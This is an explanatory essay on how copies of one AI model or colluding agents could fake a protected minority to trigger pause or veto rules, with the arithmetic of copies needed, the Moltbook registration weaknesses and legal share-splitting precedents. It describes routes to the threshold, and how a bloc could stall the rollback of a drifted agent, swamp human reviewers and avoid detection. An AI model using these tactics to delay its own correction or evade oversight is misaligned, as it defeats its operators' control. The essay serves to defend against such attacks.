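# How colluding or copied AI agents can fake a protected minority, and how to prevent it

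## Dissent protections in groups of AI agents

A dissent protection is a rule that lets objecting members of a group have a decision reconsidered, delayed, referred to a human or vetoed, even if they are in the minority. Engineers have begun to write such rules for groups of AI agents that propose, check and vote on actions with little human involvement. Because AI agents are easy to copy, these groups have a weakness that human committees mostly lack. Anyone who can run enough copies, or get enough agents to coordinate, can produce the number of objections a rule requires. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed an attack of exactly this kind on a group of AI agents, though researchers have observed several of its components separately.

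Suppose 100 agents share a memory, a store of notes that each agent reads before it acts and adds to afterwards. Some of the notes turn out to be wrong, and one agent proposes to roll the memory back to last week's version. Under a plain majority rule, 51 votes would decide the matter. If the designer has added a clause that pauses the rollback for human review when 10% of the agents object, ten agents can hold up a decision that the other 90 support. This is useful when the ten have noticed that the rollback would also delete a week of good work, but if the bad notes have misled them, the clause keeps those notes in place and all 100 agents continue to read them.

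An *agent* here is one running AI system that can act, vote and object under its own identity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the usual design as a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act with tools, observe the outcome and repeat. Two agents are *copies* if they run the same model weights (the numbers that training produces), even if their names, prompts or memories differ. A *lineage* includes every agent descended from the same base model or checkpoint, so a version tuned for accounting and another tuned for legal work can belong to one lineage. The *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is responsible for it. A *drifted agent* is one whose values or goals have changed since deployment. Words such as "values" and "objecting"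 describe patterns in what these systems output, and Reid and colleagues give the same caution about "negotiating" and "colluding".

The oldest of the terms, *Sybil attack*, comes from computer networking. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers networks that protect themselves by spreading work over many computers. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants and so gains influence that depends on their number. The paper also argues that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Copying overlaps with this but can happen without fake identities. For example, if ten companies each openly deploy the same commercial model under their own names, the group contains ten copies of it.

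The *trigger threshold* is the number or share of objections needed for a protection to take effect (ten in the memory example). A *manufactured bloc* is a group of objectors that reaches the threshold only through copying, false identities or collusion.

### Why designers protect dissent

Given that risk, a designer might prefer to leave dissent unprotected and let the majority rule. The trouble is that language models in a group tend to fall in line. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled how a team of agents talks itself into or out of a mistake. Their model has four behaviours: agents withhold dissent, internalise an answer they have seen stated, reconsider after seeing someone disagree, and correct themselves toward the right answer. Discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if agents withhold dissent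 at a rate below

c* = γ / (γ + a),

where γ is the net rate of correction and a is the rate at which agents internalise a stated answer. If the two rates are equal, the team can afford to withhold up to half of its dissent. If agents internalise three times as fast as they correct, the limit falls to a quarter. Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates from conversation logs and found that instructing agents not to withhold dissent increased what the team gained from discussion. So did switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which had made agents quicker to internalise an answer and less ready to reconsider a minority one.

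Agents that yield to a majority may change little internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had yielded and found that they still represented the premise of their original answer when they stated the majority's. This is a weaker claim than saying the models still "believed" the premise, and the causal evidence covers only one model family, Qwen. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when its own earlier answer was hidden from it, and on 8% when it could see that answer. A near-unanimous vote can therefore depend heavily on what the protocol shows the agents.

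*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lone dissenter is right in a group of three AI agents. The agents ran on models from different vendors (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), none of them among the strongest of 2026, and had the roles of rigorous auditor, balanced analyst and intuitive challenger. They answered 1,754 questions from six public benchmarks in science, mathematics, common sense and factual judgement. They first answered each question alone, then debated it for two rounds, stating each time whether they had changed position and why. A majority vote on their final answers decided the group's answer. The vote split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%). That rate ranged from 14.0% on a test of pronoun resolution to 47.0% on one of the common-sense tests. Majority voting scored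 74.3% overall, and siding with the dissenter only when the dissenter was right would have raised the score to 84.3%.

Those ten points are the case for protecting dissent, but not for siding with the minority every time, which would have fixed 175 answers and spoiled 511, a net loss of about 19 points. Asking GPT-4o to read the debate and rule on it also lowered accuracy, because it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters.

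Their own method uses a statistical classifier, rather than a language model, to estimate the probability that the minority is correct. The classifier uses 22 features of each debate log. Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority held its position throughout and whether it brought in new arguments. Four describe how the votes were distributed, and eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning, made without access to the right answer. The system overturns the majority only if the estimated probability exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each benchmark, to maximise net gain while preserving at least 95% of the majority decisions that were already right. The method made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, a gain of 1.71 percentage points.

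That is a modest gain, and He and colleagues concede that thresholds fitted to such small samples may inflate it. The nine errors matter more for false minorities than the average does. In six of them, the minority was wrong but looked sound because it kept to its position, introduced seemingly independent arguments or showed high confidence. Those agents were not trying to deceive anybody, but a bloc that was could imitate the same features deliberately. The experiment did not include such a bloc. It also had only one dissenter per question, so it does not show what several dissenters acting together would do.

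### What sets a protection off, and what follows

Most protections, then, stop short of handing the minority its way. They specify a trigger and some lesser consequence.

The trigger can be a fixed number of objections, even just one. The best-established example is rollups, which are services that process transactions away from a main blockchain and post claims about the results to it. Arbitrum, one of the two largest rollups that rely on challenges, holds each claim open for seven days, during which anyone can dispute it. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) describes the resulting guarantee as "1-of-N": a single honest validator (a party that checks and posts claims) is enough to keep the rollup safe, however many others are dishonest. It also notes that someone has to be willing to check the claims, and that validators typically earn nothing for checking while there is no false claim to challenge.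 When one objection is enough, extra identities don't help an attacker trigger the rule. But anyone can then trigger it, so challengers usually have to put up a stake.

GenLayer, a blockchain whose validators run AI models, has a similar rule for appeals. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, if a participant submits a request and a bond in time, new validators join the original group to reassess the case. Kleros, a service in which token holders act as jurors, also enlarges the panel on appeal. According to *Accord* (2026), each appeal doubles the panel and adds one juror, so three jurors become seven and then fifteen, which raises the cost of bribing them.

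The consequence is harsher in the protocol of *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), where a single unresolved objection blocks acceptance. The objection must name a concrete, checkable technical issue, and the protocol ignores mere preference. An objection is resolved only if the objecting module withdraws it, or if another party supplies a documented rebuttal and the objector acknowledges it. If neither happens before the rounds run out, the proposal fails. A module can therefore veto a proposal by refusing to withdraw its objection or acknowledge any rebuttal.

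A second type of trigger is a share of the population, as in the memory example. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes one for group deliberation supported by language models, in which objections from, say, 20% of active participants force reconsideration of an output. Unresolved disputes go to human facilitators, who also have a veto but must document their reason for using it. To prevent flooding, each participant can make only three challenges per round. This limit works well among people, but if the participants were agents, a principal with ten copies could make thirty challenges per round.

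The third type reserves the power for particular members, regardless of how many members are on each side. Some decentralised autonomous organisations, which govern themselves by token-holder votes, already work this way. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found 11 protocols that give some authority a veto. In one of them, Venus, a majority of the registered votes backed a proposal to take control of the organisation's treasury, and the veto holder cancelled it. The objection to this arrangement is that the same party can cancel any other proposal too. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a more limited version for economies of AI agents. A registered adjudicator agent may freeze another agent, but only if it has no associated producer agent in the same mission and has not used up its turns.

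### One rule line by line

Several of these elements come together in the rule that He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, designed for AI agents that operate cloud computing systems. An agent that wants to do something consequential, such as shutting down a server, cannot simply do it. The system first assembles a structured record of the proposed action, the relevant circumstances, the policies that apply, the risk and the limits within which the action may run. A set of evaluators then examines that record, and each returns "approve", "reject" or "abstain". The rule turns their answers into one of three decisions:

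- **Reject** if any evaluator with veto power rejects, or if the number of rejections reaches a threshold r.
- **Approve** if no veto-holder rejects, rejections stay below r, and approvals reach a quorum k.
- **Escalate** in every other case.

Suppose seven evaluators vote, with k set at 4 and, for illustration, r at 3, and nobody uses a veto. Five approvals and two rejections approve the action. Four approvals and three rejections block it, even though a majority was in favour. Three approvals, two rejections and two abstentions reach neither threshold, so the case escalates. This makes r a trigger threshold in the sense above, because a minority that reaches it blocks the action outright. He and Yu regard disagreement itself as a sign of risk, and the system keeps every evaluator's answer for later audit.

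The prototype has seven evaluators in five classes, which check policy, the state of dependent systems, risk, simulated effects and the need for human involvement. Low-risk actions need three approvals from at least two classes, and high-risk actions need four from at least three. For protected resources, the dependency and human-escalation classes also hold vetoes. Requiring approvals from different classes guards against one component's error authorising an action, but the formal rule has no such requirement for rejections. Three rejections from evaluators in the same class therefore count as three, even if those evaluators share a flaw.

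The asymmetry is reasonable if blocking is the safe outcome, which it generally is when the proposed action is shutting down servers. But when the action is a repair, as with the corrupted memory, blocking it leaves the damage unrepaired.

He and Yu treat the agent proposing the action as untrusted but assume that the verification layer, including its evaluators, is uncompromised, so they do not claim to handle hostile evaluators. In their test of 10,000 synthetic requests, the system blocked or escalated all 2,400 that were unsafe or adversarial. These cases involved missing context, stale data, protected targets, attempts to stretch an approval after the fact and malformed evaluator outputs, but none involved evaluators colluding to reject requests. Their metrics also omit the rate of wrongful blocking among the 7,600 admissible requests, a rate that a manufactured bloc would raise.

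### Proposals, tests and working systems

The 20% trigger for deliberation and AgentCity's freezing power are proposals. The rule from He and Yu has a working prototype and a synthetic test, and the protocol in which one objection blocks acceptance has a feasibility study. Minority Sentinel has results on benchmark questions. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) reports an experiment with just two agents, one of which reviews the other. The experiment keeps the review the same and changes only the rule for when it may prevail. Requiring evidence before the reviewer could overrule the other agent protected decisions that were already correct. A more permissive rule could do better when acceptable but second-best proposals were common and the reviewer could improve them.

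Almost all the deployed rules come from blockchains, including Arbitrum's dispute window, Kleros's appeals, the vetoes in token-governed organisations, and UMA's challenge process. UMA proposes an answer to a factual question and holds a token-weighted vote only if someone challenges it. According to *Accord*, one actor with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market on the betting site Polymarket in March 2025. These systems show that challenge rules can run at scale with money at stake and that a single interest can sometimes carry the vote, but they don't show how AI agents behave under such rules.

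GenLayer comes closest because it uses AI models as judges, but Forbes' *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* (2026) reported that Internet Court, GenLayer's main application for settling disputes between agents, was still in limited use. There is also one unplanned case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* cites METR's report that agents meant to work in isolation had found a shared channel and adopted their own conventions for holding, vetoing and stopping work.

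### What a count of objectors assumes

Every rule that requires more than one objection relies on the objectors being independent. GenLayer makes this assumption explicit by citing Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. A threshold of ten objections also depends on independence. Suppose ten agents each object mistakenly to one sound decision in twenty. All ten will object to the same sound decision about once in ten trillion sound decisions if they err independently, but once in twenty if they are copies that always object together.

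Real groups fall somewhere between those extremes, and He and colleagues built Minority Sentinel on the premise that even models from different vendors make correlated errors. He and Yu warn that a set of their own evaluators protects less than the size of its quorum suggests if the evaluators share a data source, a way of failing or a blind spot. Their warning is about missed dangers, but it applies equally to objections, because a shared flaw can produce several rejections as easily as several approvals.

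Who runs a group of agents determines whether anyone can check that its members are separate. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single operator can look up which of its agents are copies. Several organisations would have to share that information with each other, and in an open environment there may be nobody who has it. The clause in the memory example does not require this check. It counts ten identities regardless of the weights each agent runs, the principal behind it, or the notes it read before it objected.

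## How a false minority reaches the threshold

Suppose two of the 100 agents already object to rolling back the shared memory, and someone wants enough further objections to trigger the pause. They may be a person with an interest in the outcome or a drifted agent with access to the tools that deploy agents. They can get the missing objections in three ways: by registering extra identities, running copies of an agent that already objects, or recruiting agents that really are distinct.

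### Three routes to the threshold

Registering extra identities is the classic Sybil attack. The attacker needs an open registration process and a script, but very little computing power, because one process can hold ten sets of credentials and submit ten objections. An observer who has only the vote log sees ten names, but one who also has the registration records may find that the accounts appeared within minutes of each other, share an owner's email address, or do nothing except object. An attacker can avoid most of these signs by registering the accounts slowly and giving each some ordinary work.

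With copying, every objector is a running agent with its own process and logs, so checking that each identity belongs to a working agent won't expose the copies. The attacker needs either permission to deploy agents or possession of the weights, and has to pay for the computing power each copy uses. If the agent drifted because further training altered its weights, every new copy inherits the change. If it drifted because of notes it read, a fresh copy will behave normally until it reads those notes, so the attacker has to copy the memory too. In the memory example, new copies get the notes by default because all the agents read the same store.

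The operator can trace the names back to one set of weights, while an outsider usually sees only a number of similar objections. A manufactured bloc can also form this way by accident, for example when an operator's software handles a rising workload by starting extra agents from a drifted checkpoint.

An attacker who recruits existing agents doesn't need to add accounts. The attacker needs a way to reach those agents, such as the shared channel that agents found in the Hugging Face incident, and something that changes their votes, such as a persuasive argument, false evidence or a payment to their principals. The observer sees established agents, perhaps from several lineages and companies, objecting to the same decision, just as they would in honest dissent. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to find out how the agents came to object, because an audit would find nothing wrong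 with their identities.

### How many copies an attacker needs

The following is simple arithmetic, not a published result. Let *n* be the number of agents in the group, *b* the number already objecting, and *θ* the trigger threshold as a share of the group. The attacker adds *x* copies, all of which object. Each copy adds one to the objectors and one to the group, so the rule takes effect when

(b + x) / (n + x) ≥ θ.

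Solving for *x* gives

x ≥ (θn − b) / (1 − θ),

rounded up to a whole number. With 100 agents, two objectors and a 10% threshold, this is 8 / 0.9, or 8.9, so the attacker needs nine copies. The group then has 11 objectors among 109 agents, or 10.1%. Eight copies would leave it at 10 among 108, which is just short.

Recruits are already members, so they don't enlarge the group, and the attacker needs only θn − b of them, again rounded up. For the same group of 100 with two objectors:

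| Trigger threshold | New copies needed | Existing agents to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8 |
| 20% | 23 | 18 |
| One third | 47 | 32 |
| 50% | 96 | 48 |
| Two thirds | 194 | 65 |

(A rule that asks for more than half, rather than at least half, takes 97 copies.)

Capturing the 10% trigger therefore takes less than a tenth as many copies as capturing a majority, even though the threshold is a fifth as high. The difference comes from the divisor, 1 − θ, because each copy raises the number of objections required as well as the number supplied. At two thirds, that growth in the group cancels out two thirds of every copy, and the attacker has to nearly triple the population. At 10%, it cancels out only a tenth. This gives majority rules some built-in resistance to copying that minority triggers almost entirely lack. Lowering the threshold so that a small honest group can be heard reduces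 the number of copies an attacker needs by an even larger proportion.

Honest objectors further reduce the number of copies an attacker needs. If eight of 100 honest agents already object, three copies are enough to exceed the 10% threshold. A bloc therefore needs the fewest copies on decisions that are already contentious, where its objections are also harder to pick out. An attacker who doesn't want to depend on honest objectors needs 12 copies, because 12 objectors among 112 agents exceed 10%. Those 12 can also pause every later decision until the operator removes them or the group reaches 120 agents.

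A false minority can reach the threshold more easily if the rule sets it as a share of the agents that vote, rather than of all agents. If only 40 of the 100 agents vote, two honest objectors and three copies are enough to trigger it.

If the rule instead requires a fixed count of ten objections, the attacker needs eight more, however large the group is. That is about as many as the 10% rule requires for 100 agents. For 1,000 agents with the same two objectors, the 10% rule would require 109 copies, while the fixed count would still require eight, so a fixed count protects a group less as it grows. A percentage rule is weak in small groups. Among 20 agents, 10% is two objections, so the two existing objectors already meet the threshold.

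Both calculations assume that newcomers can vote. With a fixed panel, such as He and Yu's seven evaluators, an attacker can't add members and must control enough of the existing seats to block an action (three in the earlier illustration). The operator loses that protection if they fill several seats with copies of one model.

### Moltbook and the price of an identity

The cost of an attack is the number of identities it needs multiplied by the price of each. That price was close to zero in at least one large network of AI agents. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found a key to its production database in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or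 one for every 88 agents. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, so anyone could have created millions of agents with a simple loop. It also didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI system.

The ratio of 88 agents to one owner is an average across 17,000 people, and probably a poor guide to the typical owner. Neowin reported that the Wiz researcher Gal Nagli had shown that one person could create more than 400,000 accounts. If the 1.5 million includes those accounts, the average for everybody else falls to about 65. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that linking an agent to a human operator was optional, so it is also unclear how many people the database missed. None of this weakens the evidence that identities were easy to create.

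*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of Moltbook's registered agents, or 12%, had posted or commented. Moltbook had no dissent protection. If it had adopted one that required objections from 10% of registered agents, about 150,000 agents would have had to object, or roughly four in five of the active ones. Honest dissent could hardly ever have reached that threshold, but an attacker could have reached it by using a registration loop to create about 167,000 new accounts.

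Someone can therefore use idle accounts to deny a real minority its protection. In the group of 100, 12 honest objectors meet a 10% threshold. If someone adds 21 silent agents, the 12 become 9.9% of the group and lose their protection.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) analysed two weeks of activity on Moltbook and found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to less than a second. After the platform intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%. These accounts were conspicuous because they posted so much. A bloc that only has to object once per decision would produce far less data to analyse.

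Li also tried to separate agents running on their own schedule from agents that a person was prompting. The software behind most of them woke each agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggested human involvement. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The score helps in deciding whether a person is steering an agent, but it is little evidence of whether two agents have the same owner, which is what matters for counting objections. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents over two months, more cautiously treats autonomy as something an outsider cannot determine, because the site never verified it.

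The open database also let attackers steal agents' identities. Fortune (2026) reported that anyone on the internet could write to it without logging in, and Li cites a 404 Media investigation that found people could post as any agent they chose. An attacker with that access doesn't need to create new agents or persuade existing ones. Stolen identities have a genuine history and don't enlarge the group, so the attacker needs only the smaller number in the recruitment column of the table.

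### What the bloc gains

A minority trigger is easy to capture partly because it gives so little power. The bloc in the memory example can't adopt a proposal of its own, and a human reviewer may dismiss its objection. But the bloc still gains at least three things, all inferred from how such rules work.

The most valuable thing the bloc gains is time. When somebody proposes to roll back or retrain a drifted agent, a pause for review favours the drift, because the agent keeps its current weights and memory and goes on acting. This happens even if the objection is weak and eventually fails. If each review takes three days and the bloc can object again whenever the operator resubmits the proposal, four rounds delay the correction by 12 days, unless the rule caps the total delay.

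A delay can also become permanent. Suppose the operator keeps backups for 14 days and the last clean version of the memory is already seven days old. If the bloc delays the rollback by a little over a week, the operator will no longer have a clean version to restore. Even if the backup survives, the agents add useful work to the memory every day, so a later rollback destroys more of it. The objection "we would lose good work" may be weak in the first week but fairly strong by the third because of the bloc's delay. Meanwhile, the bad notes may lead some of the other agents to object sincerely, which reduces the number of copies needed next time.

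Delay helps in this way whether or not the agent is trying to preserve itself. Copies that all mistakenly judge the rollback harmful would hold it up just as effectively as copies trying to avoid correction.

The bloc can also overload the reviewers. Twelve copies can object to every decision with almost no effort, but a person has to spend time on each objection. If a review takes two hours and the bloc triggers 20 a day, the operator needs five people working eight-hour days to keep up. Reviewers who fall behind tend to skim or approve whatever is in front of them, and they may miss a real warning in the same queue. One of the multi-agent failures that concern Reid and colleagues is human oversight saturating faster than people can intervene.

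Finally, the objections look legitimate. In a log, 11 objectors out of 109 look like a principled minority, and a manager who overrides them may appear to be ignoring a safeguard. If the operator later discovers the copying, people will take the next minority less seriously, even if it is honest.

### Re Dee Valley Group

The closest human precedent is an English company case from 2017, in which an employee tried to stop a takeover by giving away shares one at a time. The investment fund Ancala offered 1,706 pence a share for Dee Valley Group, a water company in north-east Wales and north-west England. Severn Trent, a much larger water company, offered 1,825 pence, and Dee Valley's board recommended that offer. Many employees and local people feared for jobs and the company's independence.

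Severn Trent used a scheme of arrangement, which binds every shareholder to sell if a shareholder vote passes and a court approves. Section 899 of the Companies Act 2006 sets two tests for the vote. Those in favour must hold at least 75% by value of the shares voted, and they must also be a majority of the shareholders voting, counted one each. Under this second test, the headcount test, many small shareholders can block a takeover that the owners of nearly all the shares support. The test counts shareholders in the same way that the clause in the memory example counts agents.

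*Dee Valley Group plc*, by Erskine Chambers, whose barristers argued on both sides, gives the fullest account of what followed. On 30 November 2016 the court ordered a shareholders' meeting, at which 830 people were then entitled to vote. In December an employee, Mr Cashmore, bought shares for £8,420. Severn Trent's solicitors, Herbert Smith Freehills, put the number of shares at 461, or about £18 each. On 3 January Mr Cashmore submitted forms giving one share to each of 443 people, and the company registered the transfers over two days, which increased the number of shareholders by about half. On 9 January another employee handed in proxy votes from most of the newcomers, all against the scheme.

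The company went to court the next day without notifying the other side. It obtained an order that let the chairman of the meeting reject votes deriving from Cashmore's shares, provided that he reported the result both with and without them. He rejected them at the meeting on 12 January. On that count, 363 shareholders were in favour and 32 against, so the scheme had the support of 92% of the shareholders counted and 87% of the shares. If he had counted the rejected votes, 466 shareholders would have been against, and the scheme would have failed.

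Accounts of the case give the number of new shareholders as either 443 or 434 because Cashmore gave shares to 443 people, of whom 434 voted. Simmons & Simmons' *An attempt to defeat a scheme of arrangement by splitting shares fails* (2017) also gives 434 as the number of disallowed votes, which matches the drop from 466 votes against the scheme to 32. National Law Review's *Takeover Schemes and Share Splitting* (2017) reports that 466 of 828 voters opposed the scheme, which implies 362 in favour rather than 363.

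The copy-cost formula fits this case well, since the gifts enlarged the electorate just as copies would. With 395 original voters and 32 objectors, 331 new votes against the scheme would have produced a tie and denied it a majority. Cashmore's group exceeded that number by 103. At £18 a share, 331 votes would have cost about £6,000, to stop a takeover worth £84 million. Had the law allowed 10% of those voting to block the scheme, he would have needed nine new shareholders, at a cost of about £165. The new votes made no practical difference to the 75% test, because the new shareholders together held 0.03% of the shares voted.

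### Why the court excluded the votes

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Chancellor of the High Court, approved the takeover on 8 February 2017. He held that a class meeting called by the court differs from an ordinary company meeting in that shareholders must vote for the benefit of the whole class, and the chairman may protect the meeting against manipulation that would defeat its statutory purpose. He concluded that the newcomers' conduct could only be explained as a strategy to defeat the scheme through the headcount test. In his view, they could not have considered the interests of the class they had just joined, and nobody had any other reason to acquire a single share after the court had called the meeting.

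The case is useful here because the 443 were real and distinct people. Each was properly on the register, and nobody had invented an identity or voted twice. Cashmore said in evidence that he had offered a share to anyone who "wanted their say" and had made no agreement about how they would vote. More than 300 of them later told the company why they objected, and their reasons included their own jobs, a relative's job and the effect on customers. The court found share-splitting objectionable however sincere the participants were, and it did not find them dishonest.

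A system that verified every participant as a unique individual would therefore have admitted all 443. For groups of AI agents, proof of separate identity likewise blocks the first route but not the third. The chairman had to rely instead on the pattern he knew of at the time of the meeting. The register had grown by half in a few days, each newcomer held one share and had paid nothing for it, and they all voted the same way. He didn't know their motives, and the judge warned against routinely questioning shareholders about theirs.

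That pattern was unusually clear, and a more patient organiser could avoid it. IFLR's *The grand scheme of things* (2017), by a lawyer at the firm that advised Dee Valley, describes how somebody could hand out shares to employees long before any bid was expected, or how an activist could buy several small blocks through different nominees. The AI equivalent would be to deploy copies months before the decision that matters and let them do ordinary work until then.

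A more basic difficulty with the ruling is that it gives the person running the vote the power to discard objections. Tsagas (2018), in *Power dynamics in changes of corporate control*, doubts that the chairman had the legal authority to decide which shareholders could vote, and criticises the court for not discussing when a gift of shares comes too late to count. The newcomers arguably had a genuine interest in the company's future, and they lost their say because of how they had obtained it. The higher courts never considered these points. The judge gave permission to appeal because of the case's importance, but the objectors withdrew. Tsagas, in *Use and Abuse of power in changes of corporate control*, attributes this mainly to the cost of an appeal, which was roughly £80,000, more than nine times what Cashmore paid for his shares.

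### Re PCCW and the reverse case

Eight years earlier, in Re PCCW (2009), a Hong Kong court had dealt with the same tactic, but there the added shareholders voted for the scheme, which would have taken the telecommunications company PCCW private. The headcount was 1,404 in favour and 859 against. Hong Kong's financial regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, said in *Court of Appeal publishes ruling in PCCW case* (2009) that share-splitting and other artificial arrangements accounted for more than 800 of the votes in favour, and that the scheme would have failed without them. The South China Morning Post reported an allegation that an insurance director had divided 500,000 of his shares among 495 employees.

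The first judge held that splitting shares was lawful and approved the scheme. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed her decision and called vote manipulation a form of dishonesty, which the English court later did not do.

An anonymous tip revealed the plan. *Vote-rigging plan for PCCW meeting* (2009), an article on the investor site Webb-site.com, then compared the share register with a list of insurance agents and found that many of the new shareholders' names matched. To prove the plan, the regulator had to interview 91 witnesses, analyse over 6,000 voting records and file 33 boxes of evidence, all for one vote. An operator of AI agents would have better logs than a share register, but would need to do that kind of investigation much more often if a bloc could object every day.

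Tsagas points out a legal difference between the two cases. In PCCW, the manipulated vote produced a yes, and the court could still refuse approval at the next stage. In Dee Valley, the manipulated vote would have produced a no. The court had jurisdiction only if the scheme passed the headcount test, so if the chairman had been wrong to exclude the votes, no judge could have revived the scheme. The dispute therefore had to be about whether to count the votes. A rule that lets a minority of agents block a rollback outright puts its operator in the same position. Unless a later stage can override the block, the operator can stop a false minority only when the system counts the objections.

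## Why copies of one model object together

In the Dee Valley case, someone had to find 443 people, give each of them a share and collect their votes in time for the meeting. Copies of one AI model can form a similar bloc without an organiser. They run the same weights, so if those weights lead one copy to misjudge a proposal to roll back the shared memory, the others will probably misjudge it too. This can happen without any messages between the copies and without anyone wanting the rollback to fail, so an investigator who searched the logs for coordination would find none. The copies are also unlikely to correct each other because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents built on one model tend to share blind spots.

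### Drift in weights and drift in memory

Copies always share drift in their weights, but they share drift in memory only if they read the same notes. Drift in the weights can affect tasks far removed from the training that caused it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly on unrelated tasks. An operator who retrains a group of agents for one narrow job could likewise change how all of them judge a rollback. A single bad update can make every copy faulty at once, which is a problem for voting protocols that tolerate only a limited number of faulty members.

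Drift in memory is easier to confine to one copy. If ten copies keep separate memories and one copy's memory contains misleading notes, only that copy makes a mistaken objection.

Agents with separate memories can still pick up a bias from each other's messages. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on hiring panels of four agents with different roles, such as judging experience or subject knowledge. In the basic version, all four ran the same model. The panels scored 8,000 synthetic résumés, made from 200 originals by varying the candidate's gender and ethnicity. One agent's prompt told it to nudge its scores towards stereotypes. The other agents, which read its scores and reasons between rounds, took on the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the biased agent. Rerunning the panels with different random seeds made little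 difference, and neither did mixing models from different families. But these were short test exchanges, and measurements of drift in agents running for months seem to be scarce.

### The one-factor model

Shared weights, shared notes and shared conversations all make agents' objections rise and fall together. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, describe this with a model that lenders also use to estimate how many loans will default at the same time. Each agent gives a proposal a score:

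Z_i = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · ε_i

Here Z_i is the score from agent *i*. *W* is a common factor, the same for every agent looking at that proposal, and ε_i is a private factor, drawn separately for each agent. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent objects to the proposal if its score is above a cutoff and otherwise approves it. An agent with a cutoff of 1.28, for example, objects to 10% of proposals.

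The correlation ρ (rho) sets the weight of the common factor relative to the private ones. When ρ is 0, only the private factors matter, so the agents are independent. As ρ approaches 1, the common factor dominates and the agents all vote the same way. The square roots keep the spread of the scores constant, so changing ρ affects how often agents object *together* but not how often each one objects.

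Li and Hai estimate ρ separately for good and bad proposals. Otherwise, agents would look correlated merely because they could all tell good proposals from bad ones.

The correlation ρ is *latent* because it applies to the agents' underlying scores, which nobody observes, and not to their votes. Suppose each agent objects to 10% of proposals and one agent has just objected. If the agents are independent, the chance that a second agent objects to the same proposal is still 10%. By the formula, the chance is about 39% at a latent correlation of 0.6 and about 61% at 0.84.

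### Ten agents and a trigger of five

The table applies Li and Hai's formula to an invented group of ten such agents under two rules. One pauses a decision when five agents object, and the stricter one requires seven objections.

| Latent correlation ρ | Five or more object | Seven or more object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.16% of proposals | 0.0009% |
| 0.60 | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.84 | 9.2% | 6.2% |
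| 1 (identical votes) | 10% | 10% |

A designer who assumed independence would expect the five-objection rule to trigger a pause about once in every 600 proposals, or once a month at 20 proposals a day. With a correlation of 0.84, the reviewers would get almost two pauses a day, even though no individual agent had become more likely to object.

Raising the trigger to seven objections makes an accidental pause almost impossible when the agents are independent. It achieves much less when they are copies, and nothing if the copies always vote identically, because there is then a seventh objection whenever there is a first. Li and Hai prove more generally that as ρ approaches 1, every threshold rule in a group of fixed size behaves increasingly like a single agent.

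Enlarging the group doesn't solve the problem either. If agents are independent and each objects 10% of the time, the chance that at least half object falls towards zero as the group grows. With a correlation of 0.6, that chance levels off at about 4.9%, because a larger group averages out the private factors but not the common factor.

Correlation has the opposite effect on rules that need only one objection. Suppose each of ten agents would notice a certain kind of dangerous proposal 30% of the time. At least one of them objects 97% of the time if they are independent, but only 30% of the time if they are identical. A group of copies can therefore set off a five-objection rule far too often and still miss most of the dangers that a one-objection rule is meant to catch.

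### How correlated the models are

Li and Hai measured these correlations on four tasks where a model had to approve or reject something with a known right answer. The models checked 400 factual claims against evidence, 400 worked solutions to maths problems (half with a planted arithmetic error), 357 short programs (157 with a planted bug) and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They ran 20 open-weight models on their own hardware and queried another eight remotely, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0, which minimises randomness in the output, and three times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes.

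Repeated runs of the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. The median is at the method's upper limit, so it is best read as "too close to identical to tell apart". A majority vote over three runs of one model brought almost no improvement. Open-weight models from different families were less alike, with correlations of about 0.58 on good proposals and 0.60 on bad ones, but they were still far from independent. These averages exclude pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything, because such votes give no stable estimate.

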